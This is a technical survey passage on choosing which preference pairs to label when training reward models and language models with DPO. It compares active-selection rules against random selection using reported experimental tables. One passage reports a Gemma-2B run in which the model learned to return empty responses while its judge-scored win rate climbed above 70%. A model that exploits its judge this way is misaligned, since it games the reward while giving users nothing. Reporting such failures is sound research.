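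Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the smallest-margin and highest-entropy rules always rank pairs the same way. The preference probability is p = σ(m), where m is the reward margin, so entropy depends only on the size of m and falls as it grows. The same is true of p(1 − p). Doubling every margin would change the entropies but not their order, so an overconfident model picks the same pairs as a well-calibrated one that ranks them the same way.

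With an ensemble, choosing the smallest average margin and choosing the highest entropy can select different pairs. Suppose both halves of the ensemble give one pair a margin of 0.5, while one half gives a second pair a margin of −3 and the other gives it 4.5. The second pair has the larger average margin (0.75 against 0.5), but its average probability is 0.52 against 0.62, so it has the higher entropy. The average probability reflects some of the ensemble's disagreement, which cancels out in the average margin.

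### Why batches become redundant

The scores in the table are correct only for the next label. Suppose the pool holds ten almost identical pairs of tenancy agreements, each with a design gain of 1.42. After one is labeled, a second would add only 0.59, and a third would add 0.37, about as much as the soup recipes. A developer who sorts the pool once and takes the top ten will pay to label all ten of these pairs, though each adds less than the one before.

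Preference pools contain many such groups because developers often collect several pairs per prompt. The Reddit pool has about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven pairs per prompt. If the model is unsure about one pair of summaries of a post, it will probably be unsure about the others too. Melo and colleagues examined the first batch that BALD chose from this pool and found prompts repeated many times, some more than ten times. On average, only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct.

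The ideal way to avoid duplicates is to score whole batches jointly, but Melo and colleagues consider even step-by-step approximations of this too slow for language models. A faster method is to draw pairs at random, giving those with higher BALD scores a higher chance of selection. This breaks up some groups of duplicates but still relies entirely on the reward model's own uncertainty estimates, which may be wrong.

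### Adding a reward for new prompts

The rule that Melo and colleagues propose is called BAL-PM, short for Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling. It picks the pair with the highest value of

BALD score + β × entropy of the chosen prompts

The first term comes from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second measures how spread out the chosen prompts would be in the language model's embedding space if the candidate were added. It uses no preference labels, so errors in the reward model cannot distort it.

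Estimating the entropy of a set of points normally requires their density. BAL-PM instead uses distances between neighbours, and after dropping constants the second term becomes

log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

Here D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all prompts in the pool and the training set, so it is large for unusual prompts. The term n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts closer to x than that neighbour. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. In theory d is the dimension of the embedding, but Melo and colleagues treated it as a setting and found that 1 worked well.

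With d = 1, the first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's term by 1, the second by a further 1/2 and the third by a further 1/3. The rule multiplies these amounts by β, which was 0.01. It updates the counts after each pick, which takes very little computation. The BALD scores stay fixed until the batch is complete and the model has learned from the new labels.

This calculation uses the whole pool because a few hundred chosen prompts give little information about where prompts are common. With the chosen prompts alone, a dense cluster can look empty because the rule has not yet selected anything from it. Using the whole pool reduced the number of labels needed on the Reddit data by about 20%.

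### How many labels BAL-PM saved

The labels were human judgements collected for an earlier study of summarisation. Melo and colleagues measured quality by the average log-likelihood of held-out labels, which is higher when a model gives 90% rather than 60% to a choice that everyone makes. They ran each rule five times and tested the models on other Reddit posts and on summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool.

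| Rule | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| BALD | No better than random | Better than random |
| BAL-PM | 33% fewer labels than random | 68% fewer labels than random |

BAL-PM also did better than three rules that sample pairs with probabilities based on their BALD scores. A model trained on about 24,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM matched one trained on the full dataset. When the frozen language model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, BAL-PM needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts. Plain BALD still did no better than random selection at those sizes, so its failure was not due to a small base model.

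Removing either term made the results worse. The rule is just BALD without the prompt term, and it goes back to picking duplicates. Without the BALD term, it spreads labels across prompts but doesn't account for what the reward model has yet to learn. The prompt term had the most influence in the early rounds, when most of the pool was new, and the BALD term gained influence as unfamiliar prompts ran out.

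Another ablation replaced BALD with the entropy of the predicted label, which also counts noise in people's judgements. That version did much worse. The prompt term cannot compensate for this noise, because a pair can have an unfamiliar prompt and still be a near-tie. But when Melo and colleagues added the prompt term to two other uncertainty measures, one based on dropout and one on extreme rewards, it improved both.

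The method still worked well when β was ten times larger or smaller, and the same value worked for both datasets and all three base models. The method depends more on the embeddings than on β. If nonsensical prompts are scattered across the embedding space, each looks new, and the rule will select them for labelling.

The size of the saving probably also depends on the pool, because much of BAL-PM's advantage comes from avoiding repeated prompts. A pool with one pair per prompt may have less repetition to avoid. Both datasets also concern summaries, and the experiments on them evaluated only the reward model. Melo and colleagues' only evidence that higher log-likelihood goes with better final responses comes from a toy problem where prompts and responses were single numbers.

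### Choosing a batch by its features

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on responses from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. They proposed two of the rules, the plain and past-aware versions of D-optimal design. The others included highest entropy, largest margin, a batch version of BALD, and a determinant rule that used only feature differences, not the predicted probabilities.

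The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and each of the 40,000 training prompts had ten responses. In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and applied each selection rule to a random 20,000 of them. They used batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels. The reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

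The evaluation used 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. It measured how closely the reward model's ranking of the 500 responses matched the correct one, and how good the response the model ranked first was. The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures, across batch sizes, and gave steadier results from run to run. The other rules were often unstable between rounds.

Shen and colleagues found that smaller batches helped the D-optimal rules but had no clear effect on the others. Smaller batches mean more frequent retraining, which refreshes both the probabilities and the features that the D-optimal rules use. More frequent updates may make little difference to a rule that picks poorly even with fresh predictions.

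The weakness of these experiments is that a published "golden" reward model supplied the labels, and the same kind of model determined the correct ranking at test time. The labels therefore contain no errors from inattention and no disagreements between labellers. The results show that D-optimal selection efficiently recovers one model's rankings, which is easier than learning the preferences of a group of people.

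### Comparing answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also allowed the rules to select pairs of responses to different prompts, so a labeller might have to compare an answer about boiling eggs with one about tax returns. This raises the number of possible pairs from the 500 prompts in a round from 22,500 to millions. In most cases, the reward model learned faster from these comparisons under every rule, and the D-optimal rules still performed best. The highest-entropy rule improved the most.

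The entropy rule doesn't account for feature differences, so it may often select two similar responses to the same prompt. Responses to different prompts usually differ in many features even when their rewards are equal, which may explain the improvement.

Cross-prompt labels also fix the constants in different prompts' scores relative to one another, while ordinary labels leave them arbitrary. But a golden reward model trained on ordinary pairs never learned meaningful constants. It can always compare a response about eggs with one about taxes because it assigns each a score, whereas people may find the comparison hard to understand. The experiment therefore shows that cross-prompt labels would be useful if people could give them, but not whether people can.

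### One label at a time in control tasks

In control tasks, a reward model scores the behaviour of a robot or simulated body, and the labeller compares two short recordings. Zhou and Biyik used 12 such tasks, including running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each task had a pool of 150,000 pairs. They started with eight labels and then selected 60 more pairs to label, one at a time, so there were no batches that could contain redundant pairs.

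Their method, PreferenceEKF, is designed to avoid retraining after every label, which takes a lot of computation. It first trains the network briefly on the eight starting labels and records how the weights change. It extracts 200 directions from these changes, along which the weights can move, and keeps a normal distribution over positions along them. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the distribution's mean and covariance without reprocessing earlier labels.

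The developer can then draw 100 sets of weights from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of any pair, which is what BALD measures. The 60-label experiment took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, almost six hours with a Laplace approximation to the whole network, and 13 hours with a sampling method applied to the last layer.

Zhou and Biyik point out that, under the filter's approximation, a label moves the model most when the predicted probability is near 0.5 and hardly at all when the prediction is confident. This limits the damage from wrong labels on clear pairs, but it should also slow the correction of confident errors, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss weights most heavily.

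For the main tests, a program labelled the pairs using each task's true reward, with enough randomness to make 5% to 15% of the labels wrong. Zhou and Biyik ran five uncertainty estimators with both random and active selection and compared the area under the test log-likelihood curve, which is larger when a model learns faster.

| Uncertainty estimator | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
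| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five. It did not clearly help PreferenceEKF, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active version only matches its random one. PreferenceEKF still learned faster than most of its competitors. Its active version beat the active ensemble by 0.05, so its random version must have beaten the active ensemble by about 0.04.

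The ensemble may have gained the most from choosing pairs partly because it learned less from random ones. A large gain over the same method trained on random pairs is therefore a poor reason to adopt that method. A developer should compare it with the best model that can be trained on the same number of labeled random pairs, and changing the estimator may help more than changing the pairs.

Zhou and Biyik found that information gain worked best as the acquisition rule across the estimators, followed by disagreement and then entropy. When they replaced information gain with either alternative, active selection no longer helped the last-layer sampler, and it still did not help PreferenceEKF.

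Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison on all 12 tasks with labels from crowd workers. None of the five estimators predicted these labels well, and none did better with active than with random selection. The researchers suspect that the workers had different preferences. PreferenceEKF represents uncertainty with a single normal distribution, which suits one labeller with consistent preferences. If one group prefers fast running and another prefers smooth running, the plausible rewards form two clusters, and a single distribution centred between them represents neither group.

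That explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not separate divided preferences from careless labelling. Sixty labels may also be too few to learn from when many conflict. The program in the main tests had a further advantage over people, because its choices followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that the models assumed.

### When active selection beats random selection

BALD failed on the Reddit posts because it chose redundant pairs, and adding a term that favors new prompts produced a 33% saving. Redundancy within a batch cannot explain the failure with crowd workers, because each model there chose one pair at a time. Diverse batches therefore remove redundancy but do not make selection work when the labels conflict or the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong.

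In the experiments with real labels, BAL-PM also did much worse with predicted entropy, which treats every doubtful pair alike, than with BALD's measure. This weakness may not show up in simulation if the simulated labeller is more consistent than people on close pairs. A developer who finds that entropy works well in simulation should repeat the test with a few hundred human labels before relying on it.

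Random selection is hardest to beat when the test pairs come from the same source as the pool. A random sample then has the same mix of easy and hard prompts as the test, while an active rule over-represents unusual prompts. This may be why BALD gained nothing over random selection on Reddit posts but did better on news articles, and why BAL-PM's saving was twice as large on the news articles. The news test had only 2,284 pairs, and one change of topic is weak evidence for a general pattern. Still, it suggests that active selection helps most when users will ask about topics that are rare in the pool.

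The developer also needs labelled pairs that the rule did not choose, to test whether the rule is working. Accuracy on the chosen pairs would be misleading, because the rule selects pairs that are difficult for the current model. Melo and colleagues used a separate validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs to decide when to stop training and to tune their method, which is more than the 24,000 labels the method needed to match the full dataset. They used the same set for every rule they compared, so the comparison with random selection is fair. But a developer starting with no labels would also have to pay for a validation set, and a small one would make it harder to choose settings such as β.

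## Choosing which pairs to label when training the language model

Developers often skip the reward model and train the language model directly on labelled pairs, usually with DPO. They still have to choose which pairs to label, but the most useful pairs may differ from those that would best train a reward model, because the labels now have to improve the language model's answers.

Anyone can predict the label for the polite answer and the insult in the previous section's invented pool, so it teaches a reward model almost nothing. But DPO uses that label to make the polite answer more probable relative to the insult, which is valuable if the language model still produces insults. Conversely, a label on two equally good answers about eggs may help a reward model measure how people trade completeness against brevity, but a language model that learns to favour one of them doesn't give better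 answers.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *ActiveDPO* that choosing pairs to improve a reward model improves the language model's final answers only if the later reinforcement learning takes advantage of the better reward model. Their method therefore chooses pairs using the language model itself, as do several others.

### Confident rankings that may be wrong

An early method of this kind comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It uses two signals, the entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt and the absolute implicit margin between two responses. In their summarisation experiment, each round worked as follows:

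1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random, sample eight responses to each, and estimate the entropy as the average of −log π(y|x). Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
2. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt with the latest version of the language model.
3. Keep the 128 pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins and have GPT-4 label them.
4. Return the language model to its starting weights and train it with DPO on all the labels collected so far.

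High entropy means that the language model spreads its probability over many responses, and Muldrew and colleagues expected its preferences to be wrong more often on such prompts. The second filter picks the pairs that the model ranks most confidently, despite the argument for small margins, because a label produces a large correction when the model confidently prefers the wrong response. Apart from the constant β, a pair's weight in the DPO gradient is 1 − σ(signed implicit margin), the same formula as for a reward model.

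When the absolute implicit margin is 3, a pair has a weight of 0.05 if its label agrees with the model's ranking and 0.95 if the label contradicts that ranking. The table compares these weights with those for smaller margins and shows the average weight for different error rates.

| Absolute implicit margin | Weight if the label agrees | Weight if it contradicts | Average if 10% contradict | Average if 30% contradict | Average if 50% contradict |
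|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The averages weaken the argument, because large margins give a larger average weight than small ones only if the model is wrong more than half the time. At an error rate of 30%, the average is 0.32 for a margin of 3 and 0.48 for a margin of 0.2. Large margins do, however, shift the weight toward pairs that the model had ranked wrongly. At the same error rate, these pairs receive about 90% of the total weight at a margin of 3, compared with 34% at a margin of 0.2, so training at the larger margin mostly corrects mistakes. Choosing large margins also excludes pairs of nearly identical responses, from which DPO could learn little whatever the label.

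The same weights make labelling errors harmful, since a mistaken label on a pair that the model ranks correctly also gets a weight of 0.95 at a margin of 3. Muldrew and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when they asked it twice about each of 50 pairs, while GPT-3.5 did so about 60% of the time. They used GPT-4 as the labeller, so their results give little evidence of how the rule works with inconsistent labellers.

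They tested the method on two models with just under a billion parameters each. One completed film reviews, with positive sentiment as the main criterion, and GPT-4 compared its reviews with those of the untrained model. The other summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over nine runs, with standard errors between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

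| Task and number of labels | Random | High entropy | Large margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing by margin beat random selection by one to six points in these rows. On reviews, 512 labels chosen with both filters gave a win rate of 89%, slightly above the 88% that random selection reached with 768. With only the first 128 labels, the rules did about equally well, as expected, because implicit margins cannot rank pairs before any training. Entropy alone helped little, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend the margin alone as the simpler method.

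They also compared the model's rankings with GPT-4's labels. Selection by margin picked many pairs that the model had ranked confidently but wrongly, while random selection gave a fairly even spread of predictions. This supports their explanation of the gains. But GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, and the models were far smaller than those in common use today.

### Measuring uncertainty with gradients

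The method of Lin and colleagues doesn't use the implicit margin at all. It looks for pairs that would change the language model in ways that earlier labels have not. For each response, it computes the gradient of the implicit reward, which records how the reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Let d be the difference between the gradients of the two responses in a pair. The method picks the pair with the largest value of

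√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d), where V = sum of d dᵀ over the pairs already selected

This score has the same form as the standard error of a margin under the Bayesian linear head described earlier, with gradients in place of the frozen features. Suppose V is 100 in one direction and 4 in another. A pair whose d has length 1 scores 0.1 if d points in the first direction and 0.5 if d points in the second, so the method would choose a pair of the second kind.

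Lin and colleagues derive the score from a bound on the model's error. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the reward comes from a sufficiently wide, fully connected network, then with high probability the error in a pair's margin is at most a constant times the score, plus a small extra term. They argue that the conclusion also holds for language models, which are transformers rather than fully connected networks.

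The score has no p(1 − p) factor, so it doesn't depend on how predictable the label is. That would be a defect if the goal were to measure reward weights precisely. It may matter less when training the language model, which can learn from a pair even if its label was easy to predict.

Applying the formula directly to a large language model is impractical, since each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Lin and colleagues make it workable in four ways:

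- They compute gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are 1% to 2% of the size of the full model.
- They project each gradient at random onto a fixed number of dimensions, such as 8,192. This approximately preserves the inner products that the formula needs.
- They recompute the gradients and retrain the model only once per batch, but update V after every selection so that the batch does not fill up with similar pairs.
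- They scale the gradients to length 1. Longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour short ones.

After each batch of labels, the method trains the language model with DPO and has it write new responses to every prompt, so the pool improves along with the model. Lin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report that their method outperformed existing selection methods on win rates and reward scores across several language models and preference datasets. They also report that different language models benefit from different data. If so, a dataset selected for one model may be a poor choice for another.

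### A strong result for random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Muldrew's rule on newer models. It used online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new responses as it trains and a judge labels some of them. The active rule kept the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The alternative drew pairs at random from the same kind of pool, with the same number of labels and training steps.

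The language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from a small DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5, and included a Skywork reward model and Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. Oh and colleagues measured how often each trained model's answers beat its answers from before DPO. They also measured the change in its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether it had lost general abilities.

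Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and language model, and active selection in the other 10. Random selection led by only 11 to 10 when the judges were the DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver reward models. It was ahead every time when the judges were from the GPT-5 family.

| Prompts | Judge | Language model | Random | Active |
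|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

In two of these rows, the actively trained model won slightly less than half its comparisons, so DPO had not improved it. On the harmlessness prompts, though, active selection gave better benchmark results than random selection for all three language models, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

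A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one run where Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver-7B, the model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, it returned an empty response to all 16 prompts in a sample, yet its win rate as scored by the judge had risen above 70%.

Active selection seemed to prevent such collapses for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts. With Beaver-7B as the judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection and rose by 0.1 points under active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. Each average covers only three runs, and the very large standard deviations suggest that a few runs account for most of the loss. For example, the Beaver-7B figures for random selection would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing.

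This protection was unreliable. On UltraFeedback, with DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B fell by an average of 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection. With the Skywork judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than nine points on average under both methods.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, because active selection generates more responses and computes their entropies and margins. How much this matters depends on the price of a label. At an assumed $3 an hour for the GPU, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, less than one label at the $0.50 used in the routing example. The delay matters a lot when a fast AI judge supplies the labels, but it would matter little with human labellers if the selected pairs were clearly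 better.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models learn most of what they need in pretraining, and that random samples of their own responses are informative enough. However, they tested only one selection rule, which combines high entropy with large implicit margins and has no term for diversity. Their result is a good reason to doubt that rule for models of this size, but it doesn't show whether gradient-based rules would do better or whether the same would hold for much larger models.

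### Learning from the difference between weak answers

The rules described so far select pairs that a model has ranked wrongly or is uncertain about. Another approach selects pairs in which one response is much better than the other. Its main support comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a language model can improve by learning to prefer one response to a worse one, even if it could already write something at least as good as both. Copying the better response would not help such a model and might harm it.

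Training with the DPO loss can make a model better than the preferred responses in its data. The loss depends only on the implicit margin between the two responses in a pair, so it pushes the model away from the worse response and towards the better one, and nothing in the loss stops this push once the model reaches the better response's level.

Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer before training.

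| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The preferred responses had fewer headings than the model already produced, yet training the model to prefer them to responses with even fewer raised its number of headings to 81. The results from the reversed and equal pairs rule out that preference training in general adds headings. But the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. If the better responses in a dataset also tend to be longer, DPO may exaggerate their length in the same way.

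The effect was much smaller for overall quality. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues removed all responses from UltraFeedback written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. In another, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

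| Model and data | Before training | Imitating the preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Reversing the pairs in the last row lowered the score to 63.2. DPO gains only 0.4 to 1.2 points, but the contrast with imitation is clear, particularly on the weak UltraFeedback pairs.

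The largest test started from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. Its developers collected responses from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced all the response pairs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. Model size determined the labels, so no person or AI judge compared the responses. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score over 11 benchmarks.

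According to their analysis, the preferred response must not be much worse than what the language model already writes. Above that level, the size of the quality gap matters most. They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a far simpler model. In that setting, even if two teachers both give misleading labels, the difference between the teachers can point in the right direction, and learning from it improves an already good student with high probability.

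Pairs with a large quality gap tend to have predictable labels, so the judgement itself adds little information. These pairs are valuable mostly for the contrast between their responses, so that is mostly what a developer pays for when buying a label. Selection consists mainly of finding that contrast efficiently.

### Choosing two answers from thirty

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with uncertainty estimates in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and compared the result with older rules. They had 30 openly available language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each UltraFeedback prompt. Each rule then selects one of the 435 possible pairs of responses per prompt, so the rules choose between responses but not between prompts.

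An ensemble of small heads on a frozen Skywork model gives each response a range of plausible scores. After a rule chooses two responses, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scores each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The ensemble learns from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding good options by comparing them in pairs:

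- InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest range, whatever the quality of the responses.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each response from its range and picks the highest. It then draws again and picks the highest other response.
- MaxMinLCB considers the lowest plausible probability that each response beats each rival. It picks the response whose worst such figure is highest, and pairs it with the rival that gives that worst figure.

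Melikidze and colleagues add two rules that look for a large quality gap:

- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the highest score in one random draw and the lowest in another.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, the top of one response's range minus the bottom of the other's.

An invented example with five answers to one prompt shows how they differ.

| Answer | Lowest plausible score | Highest plausible score |
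|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| C | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| E | −3.2 | −2.4 |

InfoMax picks C and D because either could plausibly be much better than the other. DTS and MaxMinLCB pick A and B, the two best answers. DeltaUCB picks A and E, with an optimistic gap of 6.0, and DRTS pairs E with A, or sometimes with B. Uncertainty still affects DeltaUCB and DRTS. If C's range were −4 to 4, DeltaUCB would pick C and E, since C might then be the best answer by a wide margin.

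### What the selected pairs taught

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's labels to train a new reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO. Both started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it was before preference training. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2. For the language model, they averaged its scores on mathematics problems (GSM8K), precise instructions (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and an AI judge's comparisons of its answers to user requests (AlpacaEval 2).

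The table also includes three simpler methods. UltraFeedback's own rule pairs the best of four random responses with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always labels the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The gap is the difference between the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

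| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average score of preferred response | Gap | Language model gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 4.7 | 0.9 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.9 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.5 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
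| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 | 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.008 for the language model or 0.02 for the reward model on RewardBench 2. By that standard, InfoMax, which chooses the most uncertain pairs, produced a reward model about as good as random selection did, but a clearly worse language model. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, erratic models, so even the preferred responses were often poor. DTS and MaxMinLCB picked excellent responses but paired them with others that were almost as good.

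All four methods with gaps above 1.5 improved the language model by more than 0.1, while no other method reached 0.05. Part of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the gains were largest. Without that benchmark, DRTS still gained 0.083 on average, compared with 0.036 for random selection. With 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better language models than random selection did with 60,000.

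The advantage over random selection also appeared on three other sets of prompts, but it depended heavily on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different losses.

| Training method | Random | InfoMax | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.016 | +0.127 | +0.120 |
| IPO | +0.123 | −0.264 | +0.158 | +0.126 |
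| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.013 | +0.181 | +0.175 |

Random selection did far better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO. The gap between random selection and DRTS was 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO gap could easily be chance, because SimPO results in a separate test varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.015. Active selection with DPO also did worse than random selection with SimPO, which suggests that a developer should compare training methods before putting effort into a selection rule. When InfoMax was combined with IPO, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 76% to almost zero.

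The evidence that large gaps help a reward model is weaker still. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average RewardBench 2 gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as random selection's 0.278 in the main comparison. The average gains for the language model also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but stayed far above random selection's. The main results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the active rules' settings by performance on the same benchmarks.

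Choosing the pairs took about 32 GPU-hours, while generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so most of the extra computation for DRTS and DeltaUCB goes into generating the additional responses. These methods save money when labels are expensive compared with generating text.

### The range of quality in the pool

The two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether active selection is worthwhile, plausibly because their pools differed in how much the responses varied in quality. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, a single language model wrote all the responses to a prompt, so most were probably of similar quality, leaving even the best selection rule few pairs with a large quality gap to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models that ranged from very weak to very strong, which gave a good rule far more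 of these pairs.

A further experiment by Melikidze and colleagues supports this reading. They ran DRTS on smaller pools and trained the language model with DPO.

| Models in the pool | Language model gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| The 15 largest | +0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| The 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

When the pool contained only the 15 largest models, almost all of the gain disappeared, even though the responses were better on average. A pool of ten models of very different sizes kept most of the gain. The experiment therefore shows that DRTS needs variety, but it did not include random selection from the smaller pools, so it does not show whether the advantage of DRTS over random selection depends on variety.

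The two studies differed in their selection rules as well as their pools. Oh and colleagues used the implicit margin, which measures how training has changed the language model's preferences and may have little to do with quality. DRTS used scores from an ensemble built on a trained reward model. The implicit-margin rule might therefore have failed on the varied pool too. The results of Muldrew and colleagues also don't fully fit the interpretation, because their models generated all the responses and active selection still helped. Samples from such small models may vary more in quality, but nobody has tested that explanation. Running both rules and random selection on both kinds of pool would separate the effect of the rule from that of the pool.

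A developer can estimate how much responses vary in quality before buying many labels. A reward model can score several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and a person can check some of the pairs with the largest score gaps. If the better response in these pairs is rarely much better, adding responses from a weaker model is likely to help more than a more elaborate rule for selecting pairs.

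## Keeping large-margin or small-margin pairs from a scored dataset

A developer can train the language model on a subset of a dataset whose pairs all have labels and scores already. Published recommendations differ on which pairs to keep. Some studies keep pairs with large explicit margins, some keep pairs with small implicit margins, and others keep pairs with large implicit margins. Much of the conflict comes from which model supplied the implicit margin and whether the selection rule uses the margin's sign.

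### What a widely separated pair adds

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · [1 − σ(βu)] · (∇log π(better) − ∇log π(worse))

Here u is the change in the log-probability of the response labelled better over training, minus the same change for the other response, so βu is the signed implicit margin. The round brackets give the direction of the change, and the square brackets give the pair's weight.

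| u | Weight if β = 0.1 | Weight if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The argument for dropping pairs with large implicit margins is that they have much less weight than pairs with small margins but take about as much computation. At β = 0.1, a pair with u = 40 has about 1/28 of the weight of a pair that the model does not separate at all.

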